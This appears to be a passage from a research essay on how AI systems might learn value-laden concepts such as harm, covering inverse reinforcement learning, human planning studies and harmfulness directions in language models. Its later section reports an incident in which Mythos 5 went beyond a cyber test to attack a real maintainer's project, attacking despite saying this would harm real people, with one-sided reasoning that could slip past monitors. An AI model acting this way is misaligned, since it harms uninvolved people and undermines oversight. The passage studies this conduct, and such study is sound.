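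In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI system learns from pictures of people. The smiling people have the word "happy" written across the image, and the others have "sad". The training data don't determine whether the reward is for the smile or the word. Once the system can change the text, it can produce an unsmiling face labelled "happy", so the smile and the word no longer always occur together. Armstrong wants the system to notice this and generate both candidates for what its reward could mean. A person could then choose between them with a single answer.

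Armstrong and colleagues found that the number of candidates is less obvious than it looks. In another test, each training image shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but a machine could sort the images equally well using any of hundreds of curves and strokes. If it then sees many unlabelled images with a zero above a one or a one above a zero, it can infer that the upper and lower digits are the features that can vary separately. If the unlabelled images instead mix the left and right halves of a digit, it will separate different features.

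This partly answers the question of when to stop. The machine can use the unlabelled images to find out which distinctions have become relevant, without knowing what people care about. A person then only has to say which candidate they meant. However, the person can choose only among the differences that the machine shows them. If it asks the dog's owner whether the mirror-image dog is healthy and shows a photograph, the owner will say yes. If it adds that the dog can't digest any food, the owner will say no. A complicated plan may have thousands of consequences, so the machine needs at least a rough idea of which ones the owner would want to hear about.

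Armstrong believes that a system rewarded for videos of happy people could find the hypothesis that its reward is about actual happy people, even though the hypothesis about videos fits its data perfectly. He acknowledges that he has not proved this. He considers how hard it is to extend human values mainly an experimental question, and notes that people have sometimes extended them well. For example, extending "all men are created equal" to votes for women went far beyond what the writers intended, yet many people now regard it as a continuation of the same idea.

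### Extending concepts as people would

Carlsmith agrees with Miles that there may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts. For example, whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments may depend partly on habits of reflection specific to humans, and different humans may reflect differently. An AI system with other habits could reason impeccably and still reach conclusions we would reject. Carlsmith therefore wants AI systems to do "human-like philosophy", and compares teaching it to bringing someone up in a culture. Carlsmith also applies the motivation claim to the method of revising concepts, expecting sufficiently advanced systems to know how people would extend a concept. Carlsmith thinks the harder problem is getting them to extend it that way when they act.

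He doesn't think a machine must get every case right. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest when it matters, and a machine with a slightly inhuman idea of honesty might be too. Strange cases are also often less important because they are strange. Someone who values life may not know whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive, but the features that make it doubtful probably also make it matter less to them. Frozen brains are an exception, since a mistake about one could kill a person. A machine is also less likely to end up at a borderline case if it uses honesty as a limit on its behaviour than if it tries to be as honest as possible.

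When a machine is unsure, it can often ask. But "asking" and "saying yes" are concepts with borderline cases too, and a machine might extend them badly to new situations. A similar problem arises for human institutions. The blogger tsvibt, in *Ah Motiva 2*, considers people who value parliamentary government. They want a parliament to decide, rather than favouring a particular budget or law. If a new technology moves power somewhere that the parliament doesn't understand, the parliament can go on debating and voting while others make the important decisions. To preserve what these people wanted, someone has to work out what counts as a parliament deciding under the new conditions.

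Carlsmith suggests an order of work that would postpone many of these problems. Developers would first build systems that avoid obviously dangerous behaviour, such as killing people or lying about their motives, which takes little philosophy to recognise. They would then use those systems to help with concepts that need more care. Carlsmith worries most about manipulation, because developers may not be able to postpone clarifying that concept. People who use an advanced system to clarify what counts as manipulation have to rely on what it tells them, and by then it may already be able to manipulate their answers.

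## Experiments with simulated agents and people

In a small simulated world, researchers can choose what an agent wants and how it pictures its surroundings, then check whether a learner that sees only the agent's behaviour can recover both. Rane and colleagues (2023) ran such a test using mazes with passages that are easy to miss. They showed the agent's paths to two inference models and 100 people, and compared what each inferred about the agent's preferences.

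### Alice and the bakery

The mazes are based on a story in which Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard with buildings on every side. She could cut through some of the buildings, but she doesn't know they are unlocked. Her construal, the simplified picture of the situation that she plans with, leaves out this route, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the unlocked buildings will conclude that she prefers fast food.

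In the mazes, a pink goal and a yellow goal replace the bakery and the fast-food place, and blocks of nine squares replace the buildings. Some blocks contain a "notch", a slightly lighter square that the agent can walk through. An agent who notices notches uses them as shortcuts, while one who doesn't walks around the block. Combining the two preferences with the two construals gives four scenarios. Each simulated agent walked through three mazes.

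The reward-only model is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the agent plans with an accurate picture of the maze. The joint model evaluates every combination of preference and construal. The two models' inferences differ most when the agent prefers pink but doesn't notice notches. This agent reaches the pink goal in one maze by a route without notches. In the other two mazes, the pink goal looks walled in, so the agent goes to the yellow one.

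A simplified calculation shows why the models disagree. Suppose that all four combinations of preference and construal are equally likely at first, and that 90% of the time an agent goes to the goal we would expect from its combination.

| Prefers | Notices notches | Expected goals | Probability of pink, yellow, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | Yes | Pink, pink, pink | 0.009 |
| Yellow | Yes | Yellow, yellow, yellow | 0.081 |
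| Pink | No | Pink, yellow, yellow | 0.729 |
| Yellow | No | Yellow, yellow, yellow | 0.081 |

The reward-only model uses only the first two rows, so it assigns a 90% probability to the agent preferring yellow. Repeating the three mazes makes this error worse, because each repeat multiplies the odds in favour of yellow by nine. The joint model uses all four rows and assigns an 82% probability to the agent preferring pink.

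The actual models used every step of each path, but the results were similar. When the agent noticed notches, the joint model did about as well as the reward-only model. In the difficult scenario, the joint model correctly inferred a preference for pink, while the reward-only model assigned high probability to a wrong preference.

The joint model's success depended partly on the choice of mazes. Without the maze that has an open route to the pink goal, the simplified calculation gives pink a probability of only 34%. An agent who wants pink but sees no way to reach it behaves just like one who wants yellow, so a learner needs at least one case where the two would act differently.

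Outside mazes, such cases may be hard to find. Rane and colleagues give the example of people who don't apply for government financial support because they don't know they are eligible. An observer who overlooked this would conclude that they didn't want the money, and might never see them make a choice that showed otherwise.

### How much a wrong construal can cost

Rane and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on the damage, which they take from work by Viano and colleagues (2021). Suppose one learner allows for the person's construal and another assumes that the person knows the real rules. Each learns a policy from the person's behaviour and then acts in the real world. If the two policies earn V₁ and V₂, then

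|V₁ − V₂| ≤ [γ · R_max / (1 − γ)²] · D

Here γ is again the discount factor for delayed rewards, and R_max is the size of the largest reward or penalty. D measures how far the construal is from reality. For each situation and action, we take the difference between each result's probability under the real rules and under the construal, and add up the sizes of these differences. D is the largest total. Alice's unlocked building gives the highest possible value, 2, because she is certain to get through the door in reality and certain to be stopped in her construal.

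With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the limit for Alice is 180. This is uninformative, because every policy earns between −10 and 10 under these conditions, so the gap cannot exceed 20. The limit is more informative for small misconceptions. If Alice overestimates the chance that a door is stuck by five percentage points, D is 0.1 and the limit is 9, which is still nearly half of the largest possible gap. Rane and colleagues describe the limit as tight, meaning that losses of this size can occur. The simulations show how often such losses occur, but only for a few mazes.

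### A hundred human observers

The 100 participants watched replays of the same paths. For each simulated person, they answered true-or-false questions about whether the person realised that they could walk through notches and whether the person preferred pink to yellow. When the simulated person noticed notches, 99% of participants correctly identified a preference for pink and 98% a preference for yellow. When the person didn't notice notches, 70% correctly identified a preference for pink and 98% a preference for yellow.

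The 70% is the most informative result because it comes from the scenario in which the two models give different answers. Most participants gave the same answer as the joint model, and a majority this large would be very unlikely if everyone were guessing. But 30% gave the same wrong answer as the reward-only model.

Rane and colleagues also report that human judgements of preference correlated at 0.970 with the joint model and 0.757 with the reward-only model. Each correlation is based on only four scenarios, however many people answered. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to almost 1 for the joint model, and from about −0.75 to 0.99 for the reward-only model. These intervals overlap so much that the correlations alone can't show which model is closer to human judgement.

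The instructions probably helped too. They warned participants that notches were hard to see and that some people might not be paying attention to them. They also said that everyone goes to their preferred goal if they think it is accessible. Under this rule, a single visit to the pink goal was enough to work out the answer if the yellow goal also looked accessible. The study is therefore good evidence that people can allow for someone else's construal when they know what it might be. It is weaker evidence that they do so without prompting, or that they could think of the missing passage themselves.

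### Do people choose construals to suit their goals?

The joint model assumes that people plan with simplified pictures, and there is independent evidence for this. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that people choose these pictures according to what they are trying to do. They call the theory value-guided construal. It is the source of the formula that Aronowitz applied to hedge mazes:

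VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here c is a construal, and U(π_c) is how well the resulting plan works in the real situation. Ho and colleagues set the cost C(c) equal to the number of details in the construal.

Suppose a maze has seven obstacles, and a person's penalty is the number of steps they take plus the number of obstacles they keep in mind. If they ignore all the obstacles, they walk into a dead end and need 16 steps, for a penalty of 16. If they keep in mind only the obstacle that creates the dead end, they need 12 steps, for a penalty of 13. Keeping all seven in mind also takes 12 steps, but the penalty rises to 19. The best construal therefore contains only the obstacle that creates the dead end, though it might contain a different one if the goal moved.

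In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles, and after each maze they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They were more aware of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should include. This could be because people remember what they walk past, so Ho and colleagues designed further experiments to rule that out. In one, the obstacles disappeared after the first step, which forced people to plan in advance. Others used obstacles that affected the best plan but were far from the best path. In another, the obstacles were hidden until people moved the mouse over them, so the researchers could record which ones people looked at while planning.

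Two control groups did no planning. One looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task, and the other followed "breadcrumbs" along a path that an earlier participant had taken. After Ho and colleagues accounted for both groups' answers, value-guided construal still helped predict what the planners remembered. They also compared it with ten other predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the path. Across all nine measures of memory and attention, removing value-guided construal from a model that combined all the predictors caused the largest or second-largest loss of accuracy.

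Under value-guided construal, however, a person would have to plan with all the obstacles to find out exactly which ones are safe to ignore, which defeats the purpose of simplifying. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people instead start with an almost empty picture, imagine moving through it, and add an obstacle only when they are about to hit it. In the paper's reanalysis of data from Ho and colleagues, this model had a correlation of 0.88 with where people moved the mouse in one experiment and 0.95 in another, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. The two models predicted people's memory almost equally well.

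Chen and colleagues then designed a task in which the theories make opposite predictions. People saw a still picture of a ball above a set of obstacles and predicted which of five buckets it would fall into. The ball would hit some obstacles that didn't affect which bucket it landed in. Value-guided construal implies that people should leave these obstacles out, but people remembered them well. The new model's predictions correlated with people's memory at 0.84, and those of value-guided construal at −0.65. However, people didn't have to choose an action in this task, so it is a less direct test of how they plan.

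Attention also affects construals in ways that have little to do with usefulness. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reports that people tend to notice irrelevant obstacles close to relevant ones, and that the strength of this effect varies between people. A machine therefore couldn't reliably work out Alice's construal from her goals alone. It would also need to know where she was likely to look and which plan she tried first.

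These experiments support only a weak version of the second dependency. A person's goal influences which obstacles they keep in mind, but everyone agrees about what an obstacle is. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) describes an experiment that bears more directly on how people divide up the world. In causal-learning tasks, 70 people chose how finely to observe what they were studying. They chose medium detail in 43% of decisions, fine detail in 38% and coarse detail in 19%. Medium detail was the best choice according to a model that weighs usefulness against complexity, and people achieved more of their goals the more often they chose it. This suggests that goals can affect how fine people's categories are, although the experimenters supplied the three levels of detail.

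### Mistaken beliefs

Researchers inferred both what people want and what they wrongly believe well before the work on construals. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied people who misunderstand how a system responds to their actions. For example, someone who underestimates how slippery a road is may skid into a ditch without wanting to.

Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most crashed often. The algorithm inferred from their actions that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. It used this estimate to work out where each player was trying to go and adjusted the controls to take the spacecraft there. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less often with this help. Their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions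 rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The algorithm could learn these mistaken beliefs because it was given the player's goal in each training game, which was one of nine possible landing sites. Reddy and colleagues explain that one target wouldn't be enough. A player who believed that every action led straight to the target might do anything, so this absurd belief would fit any behaviour. With several targets, a single belief about the controls has to fit how the player aims for each of them.

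They found that learning the right beliefs was usually too difficult when the rewards were unknown. In a simulated test, a method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than one that first learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards. Rane and colleagues' joint model succeeded with only two construals to choose from, whereas a learner that allows for any belief about how the world works has far more ways to explain the same behaviour. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), which models human observers as inferring goals and beliefs together, also keeps the inference manageable by listing every combination of goals and starting situations in advance.

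### Learned biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn an agent's whole way of making decisions. They simulated one perfect planner and five biased ones, including a short-sighted planner and an overconfident one, and made a version of each that also chose somewhat randomly. They trained a neural network on 8,000 examples of each agent's behaviour in small grids to infer how the agent planned and what its goals were. They scored each method by the reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals, as a percentage of the maximum.

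| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume that the agent plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assume that the agent makes only random mistakes | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Alternate between planner and rewards, with the same start | 85.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |
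| Alternate between planner and rewards, without that start | −3.9% |

It made little difference whether the network learned both unknowns together or alternated between them. Assuming at the start that the agent was roughly competent made a very large difference, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd planners. Knowing some of the rewards was an effective substitute for that assumption.

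The network could predict the agent's actions well without inferring the right goals. When the agent was a perfect planner, learning both unknowns together predicted its actions in new grids most accurately without the helpful start, at 72.4%, and reached 63.6% with it. But the rewards inferred without the helpful start were almost useless, scoring only 2.6%, compared with 88.5% for those inferred with it.

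Shah and colleagues found that the more flexible method, learning how an agent plans, scored lower than using an exact model of its planning. For the perfect planner, the exact model scored 98.1% and the learned one about 87%. They concluded that, for the time being, machines would need to combine learning with what researchers already know about human biases. All their agents were simulated, so the study doesn't show which assumptions would work for people.

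*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) extends value-guided construal to people who tend to notice or overlook certain kinds of objects. In one example, a simulated driver overlooks ice on the road, where the car may slip into traffic cones or parked cars. An ordinary reward-only model imitated this driver poorly, even though it could add a bonus for driving on ice. The driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the best reward-only imitation mostly avoided the second patch and sometimes didn't reach the goal.

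In tests on 1,000 simulated drivers, their method estimated biases about ice and cones fairly accurately, but did worse with biases about parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so bad that even drivers who tend to overlook parked cars pay attention to them, so the tendency has little effect on what they do. In a more realistic simulator with traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the method could estimate a driver's biases from about 12 minutes of driving.

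Banerjee and colleagues assume that the machine already knows the reward, and leave joint inference of rewards and biases to future work. They also choose the possible biases in advance and test the method on simulated behaviour. Their work therefore makes it more practical to infer someone's construal when we know what they want, but they don't show how to infer both at that scale.

### Teaching robots what matters

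A robot's designers can't anticipate everything its users will care about. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that lists of features inevitably leave out some things that matter to the person giving the demonstration. Several groups have therefore let users teach the missing features directly.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), when a robot detects that none of its features can explain a person's correction, it asks for examples of the missing feature. To teach "distance from the laptop", the person might start with the robot's arm above the laptop and move it steadily away. The robot learns the feature from such movements and only then updates its estimate of what the person wants. In the follow-up study, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), participants taught useful features this way, and the resulting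 rewards worked better in new situations than those of a network that learned everything from raw data.

Newer systems let people use words. With *CIVIL* (2025), people place markers and give spoken or written prompts to show a robot which objects are relevant, and the robot can later do new versions of the task without this help. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, in which a language model uses people's corrections to add a missing feature, make an existing one more general, or hide an irrelevant one. The robot then learns a reward from demonstrations using the corrected features, which people can correct again. Its developers tested FLEX in simulated navigation, on tasks with a robot arm, and in a study with real robots where people gave corrections in their own words.

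A robot can also look for gaps itself. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that a feature should vary little between demonstrations if people care about it and demonstrate it well. If someone always carries a cup upright but at many different heights, the robot can tell the person that it is unsure about height and ask for more demonstrations. It needs to ask because the person may not care about height, or may care but have found it hard to control. Asking these targeted questions recovered people's rewards better than asking random questions or simply collecting more demonstrations.

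A person's choice of what to teach already reveals something about their values, even though these methods seem to learn the concept first and the value second. For example, a person would teach a robot "distance from the laptop" only if that distance mattered to them.

Generalising a feature can require more information about values. Suppose someone tells a robot carrying coffee to stay away from a laptop. The robot could generalise "laptop" to "electronic device" or to "thing that coffee would ruin". Only the second covers a borrowed book, and whether coffee ruins an old newspaper depends on whether anyone wants to keep it.

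### Testing a value-laden concept

The main limitation of the maze experiments is that Rane and colleagues wrote in the possible construals by hand. They acknowledge this, and that real situations have countless more features. The construals also didn't involve values. A passage is open or closed regardless of what anyone wants, and each preference appeared equally often with each construal, so knowing what an agent wanted gave no clue about whether it noticed notches. So although the experiments provide good evidence that an observer may need to know someone's construal to infer their values, they don't test whether an observer needs to know someone's values to learn a concept.

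"Contaminated" would be a good concept for such a test, because chlorine makes water safer to drink but harms fish. Participants could look after either a fish tank or a supply of drinking water. They would earn money for choosing suitable water and label each sample "contaminated" or "not contaminated". Observers would know the chemistry of every sample but not what the water was for. Some would see only a participant's labels, others only the participant's choices, and others both. All would then predict the participant's labels and choices for new samples with much more chlorine.

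If the concept of contamination depends on values, observers who have seen a person's choices should be better at predicting which new samples that person would call contaminated. Seeing the choices should help much less with a more neutral word, such as "cloudy". Researchers could also compare a model that learns the concept first, one that learns values first, and one that infers both together. A harder version would test whether observers notice that none of their explanations fit a participant who needs the water for a purpose they hadn't considered.

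None of the experiments described above has this design. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths come closer in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, which studies whether AI agents that represent the world as people do are better at learning human values. The task in the water experiment would still be easier than learning "harm", because the experimenters would assign the goals and could check every answer. People who disagree about whether vodka is a poison bring their own values, and researchers would have to measure those values without using the labels they wanted to predict.

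## Evidence from language models

In the proposed water experiment, some observers would see both a participant's labels and their choices. Ordinary writing routinely combines these two kinds of information. Someone who writes "the chlorine contaminated my tank and I lost every fish" uses a value-laden word and reveals what they wanted the water for. Language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, train on enormous numbers of such sentences without being given either the concepts or the values first. They are therefore a very large test of the circular dependence, but an uncontrolled one, because nobody has withheld one kind of information to see whether a model could learn the other without it.

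### Human-like similarities and human values

Wynn and colleagues asked whether a learner acquires human values more easily if it groups actions as people do. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and judged how similar the actions were.

The learner was a simple algorithm that predicted an action's rating from the ratings of similar actions. It was given a table of how similar each pair of actions was, but not the descriptions of the actions. The tables came from 16 models that turn text into lists of numbers and from four versions of GPT, which rated how related two actions were. A table counted as more human-like if it correlated better with people's similarity judgements.

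An invented example shows why the table matters. Suppose the learner knows that people rate stealing sweets 20 and returning a lost wallet 90, and it is considering whether to keep extra change that a cashier gave it by mistake. If its table lists this as 80% similar to stealing and 20% similar to returning the wallet, a weighted average predicts a rating of 34. If the table lists it as 30% similar to stealing and 70% similar to returning the wallet, perhaps because wallets and change both involve money, the prediction is 69. Wynn and colleagues counted any action rated below 50 as immoral, so the second learner wouldn't expect keeping the change to be immoral, and may well do it before learning that people disapprove.

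The learner spent 1,000 turns choosing among 25 of the actions and learning from the ratings. It then chose among the other 25 without feedback. In both phases, learners with more human-like tables chose better actions on average and fewer immoral ones. Mistakes about how new actions resembled old ones hurt performance more than mistakes about how the old ones resembled each other.

Wynn and colleagues repeated the test with ten kinds of rating, including honesty and fairness. Although human-like tables made learning about difficulty somewhat safer, it was the only kind for which they gave no significant advantage on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because what people find difficult depends on their own abilities. Human-like concepts also don't make everything easier to learn. In a control test where the "rating" was just the number of characters in the description, the human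 similarities were no longer the best choice.

The study is good evidence for the first dependency and suggests that it comes in degrees. In computer simulations by the same group, learners with very inaccurate tables did worse than learners with no table, so bad concepts can be worse than none. The study is weaker evidence for the second dependency. When people judge how similar stealing sweets is to dodging a fare, they may already be judging how wrong both are. If so, the table contains some of the values the learner is supposed to find. In the simulations it did so by design, because the perfect table was calculated from the morality scores.

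### How models represent harm

A second kind of evidence comes from inside the models. While a language model processes a request, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can average the activations for requests that people have labelled harmful, μ_H, and for requests labelled harmless, μ_N, and then calculate

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

s(x) = h(x) · v

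Here v is the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one, scaled to length 1, h(x) is the list of activations for request x, and s(x) is that request's harmfulness score. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the harmful average is (5, 6) and the harmless average is (2, 2), then v is (0.6, 0.8), and the two averages score 7.8 and 2.8. A new request with activations (4, 5) scores 6.4, so it looks more like the harmful requests.

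The direction this method finds might represent only that the model is about to refuse, since developers train models to refuse harmful requests. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmfulness from refusal by comparing activations at the last word of a request with those just before the model answers. When the model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the first point, but those for other accepted requests at the second.

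Zhao and colleagues then changed the models' activations for harmless requests. Pushing the activations along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse. To test whether this also changed how the models classified the request, the researchers added a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Models pushed along the harmfulness direction switched to "Certainly", while those pushed along the refusal direction generally kept answering "No". *HARC* (2026), a later study on training safer models, also describes harmfulness and refusal as separable directions.

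These models therefore have something closer to a concept of harm than to a habit of refusing. It is less clear how closely this matches the human concept. The direction is a line between the averages of two clear groups of examples that people had already sorted, so we can learn little from it about how a model would classify a borderline case such as vodka.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction can differ between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. Philosophers who think that cruel acts have no descriptive feature in common might have predicted this, since on their view different harms have little in common beyond being judged harmful. Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that people use different words to ask about different kinds of harm.

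### Defining a concept and applying it

Models can define "harm" very well, but this is weaker evidence of understanding than it would be for a person. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The paper then measured how often a model that had defined a concept correctly failed to use it.

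| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is double the share of wrong answers, because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled it so that guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this scaling exaggerates the failure and that people, too, can often define something without being able to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but human scores on the same tasks would be more convincing.

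Some models also contradicted themselves. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation to classify the result as one or the other. GPT-4o's classification didn't match what it had been asked to write in about 32% of cases, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini. But o3-mini did badly on a broader test in which models wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers. About a third of its grades differed from those expected of a model that understood the material.

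Few of the concepts in the study are value-laden, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones it tested. The study still suggests that a correct definition is not enough evidence that a model understands a value-laden concept. A model may correctly define harming someone as making them worse off, but that definition doesn't specify which changes make a person worse off.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on questions that nobody can settle by experiment. Most of the score depends on how closely a model's ratings of arguments, many of them about philosophy and the risks of AI, match those of human experts. The rest depends on answers to decision theory questions and on consistency, such as never giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5, scored 73.6, on a scale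 where guessing scores 0 and the estimated ceiling is about 91. Scores have risen fairly steadily since late 2024.

Like a test of value-laden concepts, this requires the models to match careful human judgement where no measurement is available, though it doesn't test such concepts either. It also raises the question of whose judgement they should match. One researcher, Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, although other experts who rated some of them mostly agreed.

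### Other languages and unfamiliar cases

If values determine which cases a concept covers, a model should misapply concepts most often where people's values differ or where a case is new. Existing studies provide little evidence on this. In Wynn and colleagues' study, for example, the unseen actions came from the same collection as the others, and all the raters were English speakers in the United States.

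In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) compared how three fairly small models responded to harmful requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of these requests in languages that are common online, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in rarer ones, such as Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. They still seem to have learned what harm is in the rarer languages, because a harmfulness direction calculated from the common languages also separated harmful from harmless requests in the rarer ones. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

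The level of the scores changed. In the earlier illustration, suppose the model refuses anything that scores above 5.3, halfway between the two averages. If harmful requests in Swahili average 4.8 and harmless ones 1.3, the two groups are still easy to tell apart, but the model will answer most of the harmful requests. Aziz and colleagues found such shifts in all three models. They acknowledge that the separation itself may be too weak in some cases.

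This evidence concerns languages rather than cultures. The benchmark fixes in advance which requests are harmful, so a model gets no credit for learning any difference in what Swahili speakers consider harmful. A cultural test could use Beckers and colleagues' example of the missing tip. If a model understands harm well, its answers should depend on whether the restaurant is in the United States or in a country where nobody expects tips, but not on whether the question is in English or Swahili.

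New cases are harder to test because people may not yet have an opinion for the model to match. Researchers could instead use historical cases, for example by training a model only on text from before aeroplanes, asking it whether a landowner may forbid flights over a field, and comparing its answer with what people eventually decided. If its answer came closer to theirs after it read about how much people wanted to travel and how much they disliked noise, that would be fairly direct support for the second dependency.

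### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

A recent incident provides evidence about what models do with their concepts. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in a simulated network, but the model also had access to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real harm resulted.

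During the attack, the model described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation, so it might have had a good concept of harm but a mistaken belief about the facts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the situation without internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

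After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But its rate of attack did not fall, and with all 16 additions it still attacked in every run. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depends somewhat on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, didn't attack, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested. Such suspicions are a problem for experiments of this kind generally, since a model that correctly recognises a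 simulation may attack because nobody will get hurt, or hold back because it expects to be judged.

These models may know what harm is and not care about it, or they may have the concept without always using it to choose between their options. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so the second explanation could apply to the rest. That explanation resembles Aronowitz's distinction between the concepts people know and the ones they plan with. If a model uses a concept only when somebody asks about it, the concept will show up in its answers but have little effect on its plans.

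Mistaken beliefs also played a part, but the mistakes were one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which favored finishing the task. If the models had merely been bad at telling real people from simulated ones, we would expect some bad arguments for the opposite conclusion too.

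The incident therefore supports separating the claim about motivation from the claim about the order of learning. It is a strong reason not to predict models' actions from their answers, but it gives no reason to think that they can't learn what harm is.

### Does understanding count against the worry?

The same distinction is central to an older dispute. In 2023, many people noticed that GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions, and some concluded that alignment must be easier than pessimists such as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had thought. The usual reply was that these writers had always expected a very capable AI to understand human values, and thought the difficulty would be getting it to care about them.

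In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) accepts that the institute's researchers never thought AI would fail to understand human values. But he argues that they did expect it to be difficult to produce a function that people can consult to find out how good or bad an outcome is. Understanding isn't enough for this, because an AI that understood everyone's values could lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 gives its judgements openly, and Barnett thought it was on the way to doing so about as reliably as an average person.

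One piece of Barnett's evidence is a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom follows his instructions but floods the room because they leave out most of what he wants. Soares called this fairly realistic as stories about AI go. Barnett also quotes Rob Bensinger, another researcher at the institute, who conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to become so good with language so early.

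Barnett seems to be right that GPT-4's ability to answer questions about harm is evidence against part of the original worry. If a machine had to learn values before value-laden concepts, and value-laden concepts before values, GPT-4 should have been very bad at answering these questions. The reply about caring defends only the claim about motivation, not the claim about learning. People who made only the motivation claim don't need to retract it.

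It is less clear whether an average person's judgement is good enough. Barnett thinks a higher standard would be unreasonable, since Yudkowsky himself described the problem as capturing the judgements you would make. But a machine that matched people's judgements would also share their oversights, such as failing to notice the genocide in Wentworth's example.

The AISI experiments give mixed support for consulting a model about its own plans. Once the summary contained enough information, the model usually answered a separate question correctly, so asking one before every risky step might have stopped the attack. With the original summary, however, Mythos 5 often answered that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed similar behaviour in an earlier incident at the company, because the model's bad reasoning would have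 made its actions look acceptable.

Carlsmith takes a position between the two sides in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He agrees that a model can learn what "harmlessness" means without the concept guiding its behaviour, but he thinks it matters that models learn such concepts very early in training. Natural selection couldn't make people want to maximise their genetic fitness directly, because for most of history nobody had the concept. By contrast, developers who train a model to be harmless start with a network that already represents harmlessness, which makes the concept more likely to guide what the model does. Still, he suspects that the motives of current models are strange, and notes that researchers who look for human concepts inside models are more likely to report the ones they recognise.

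### Text or feedback

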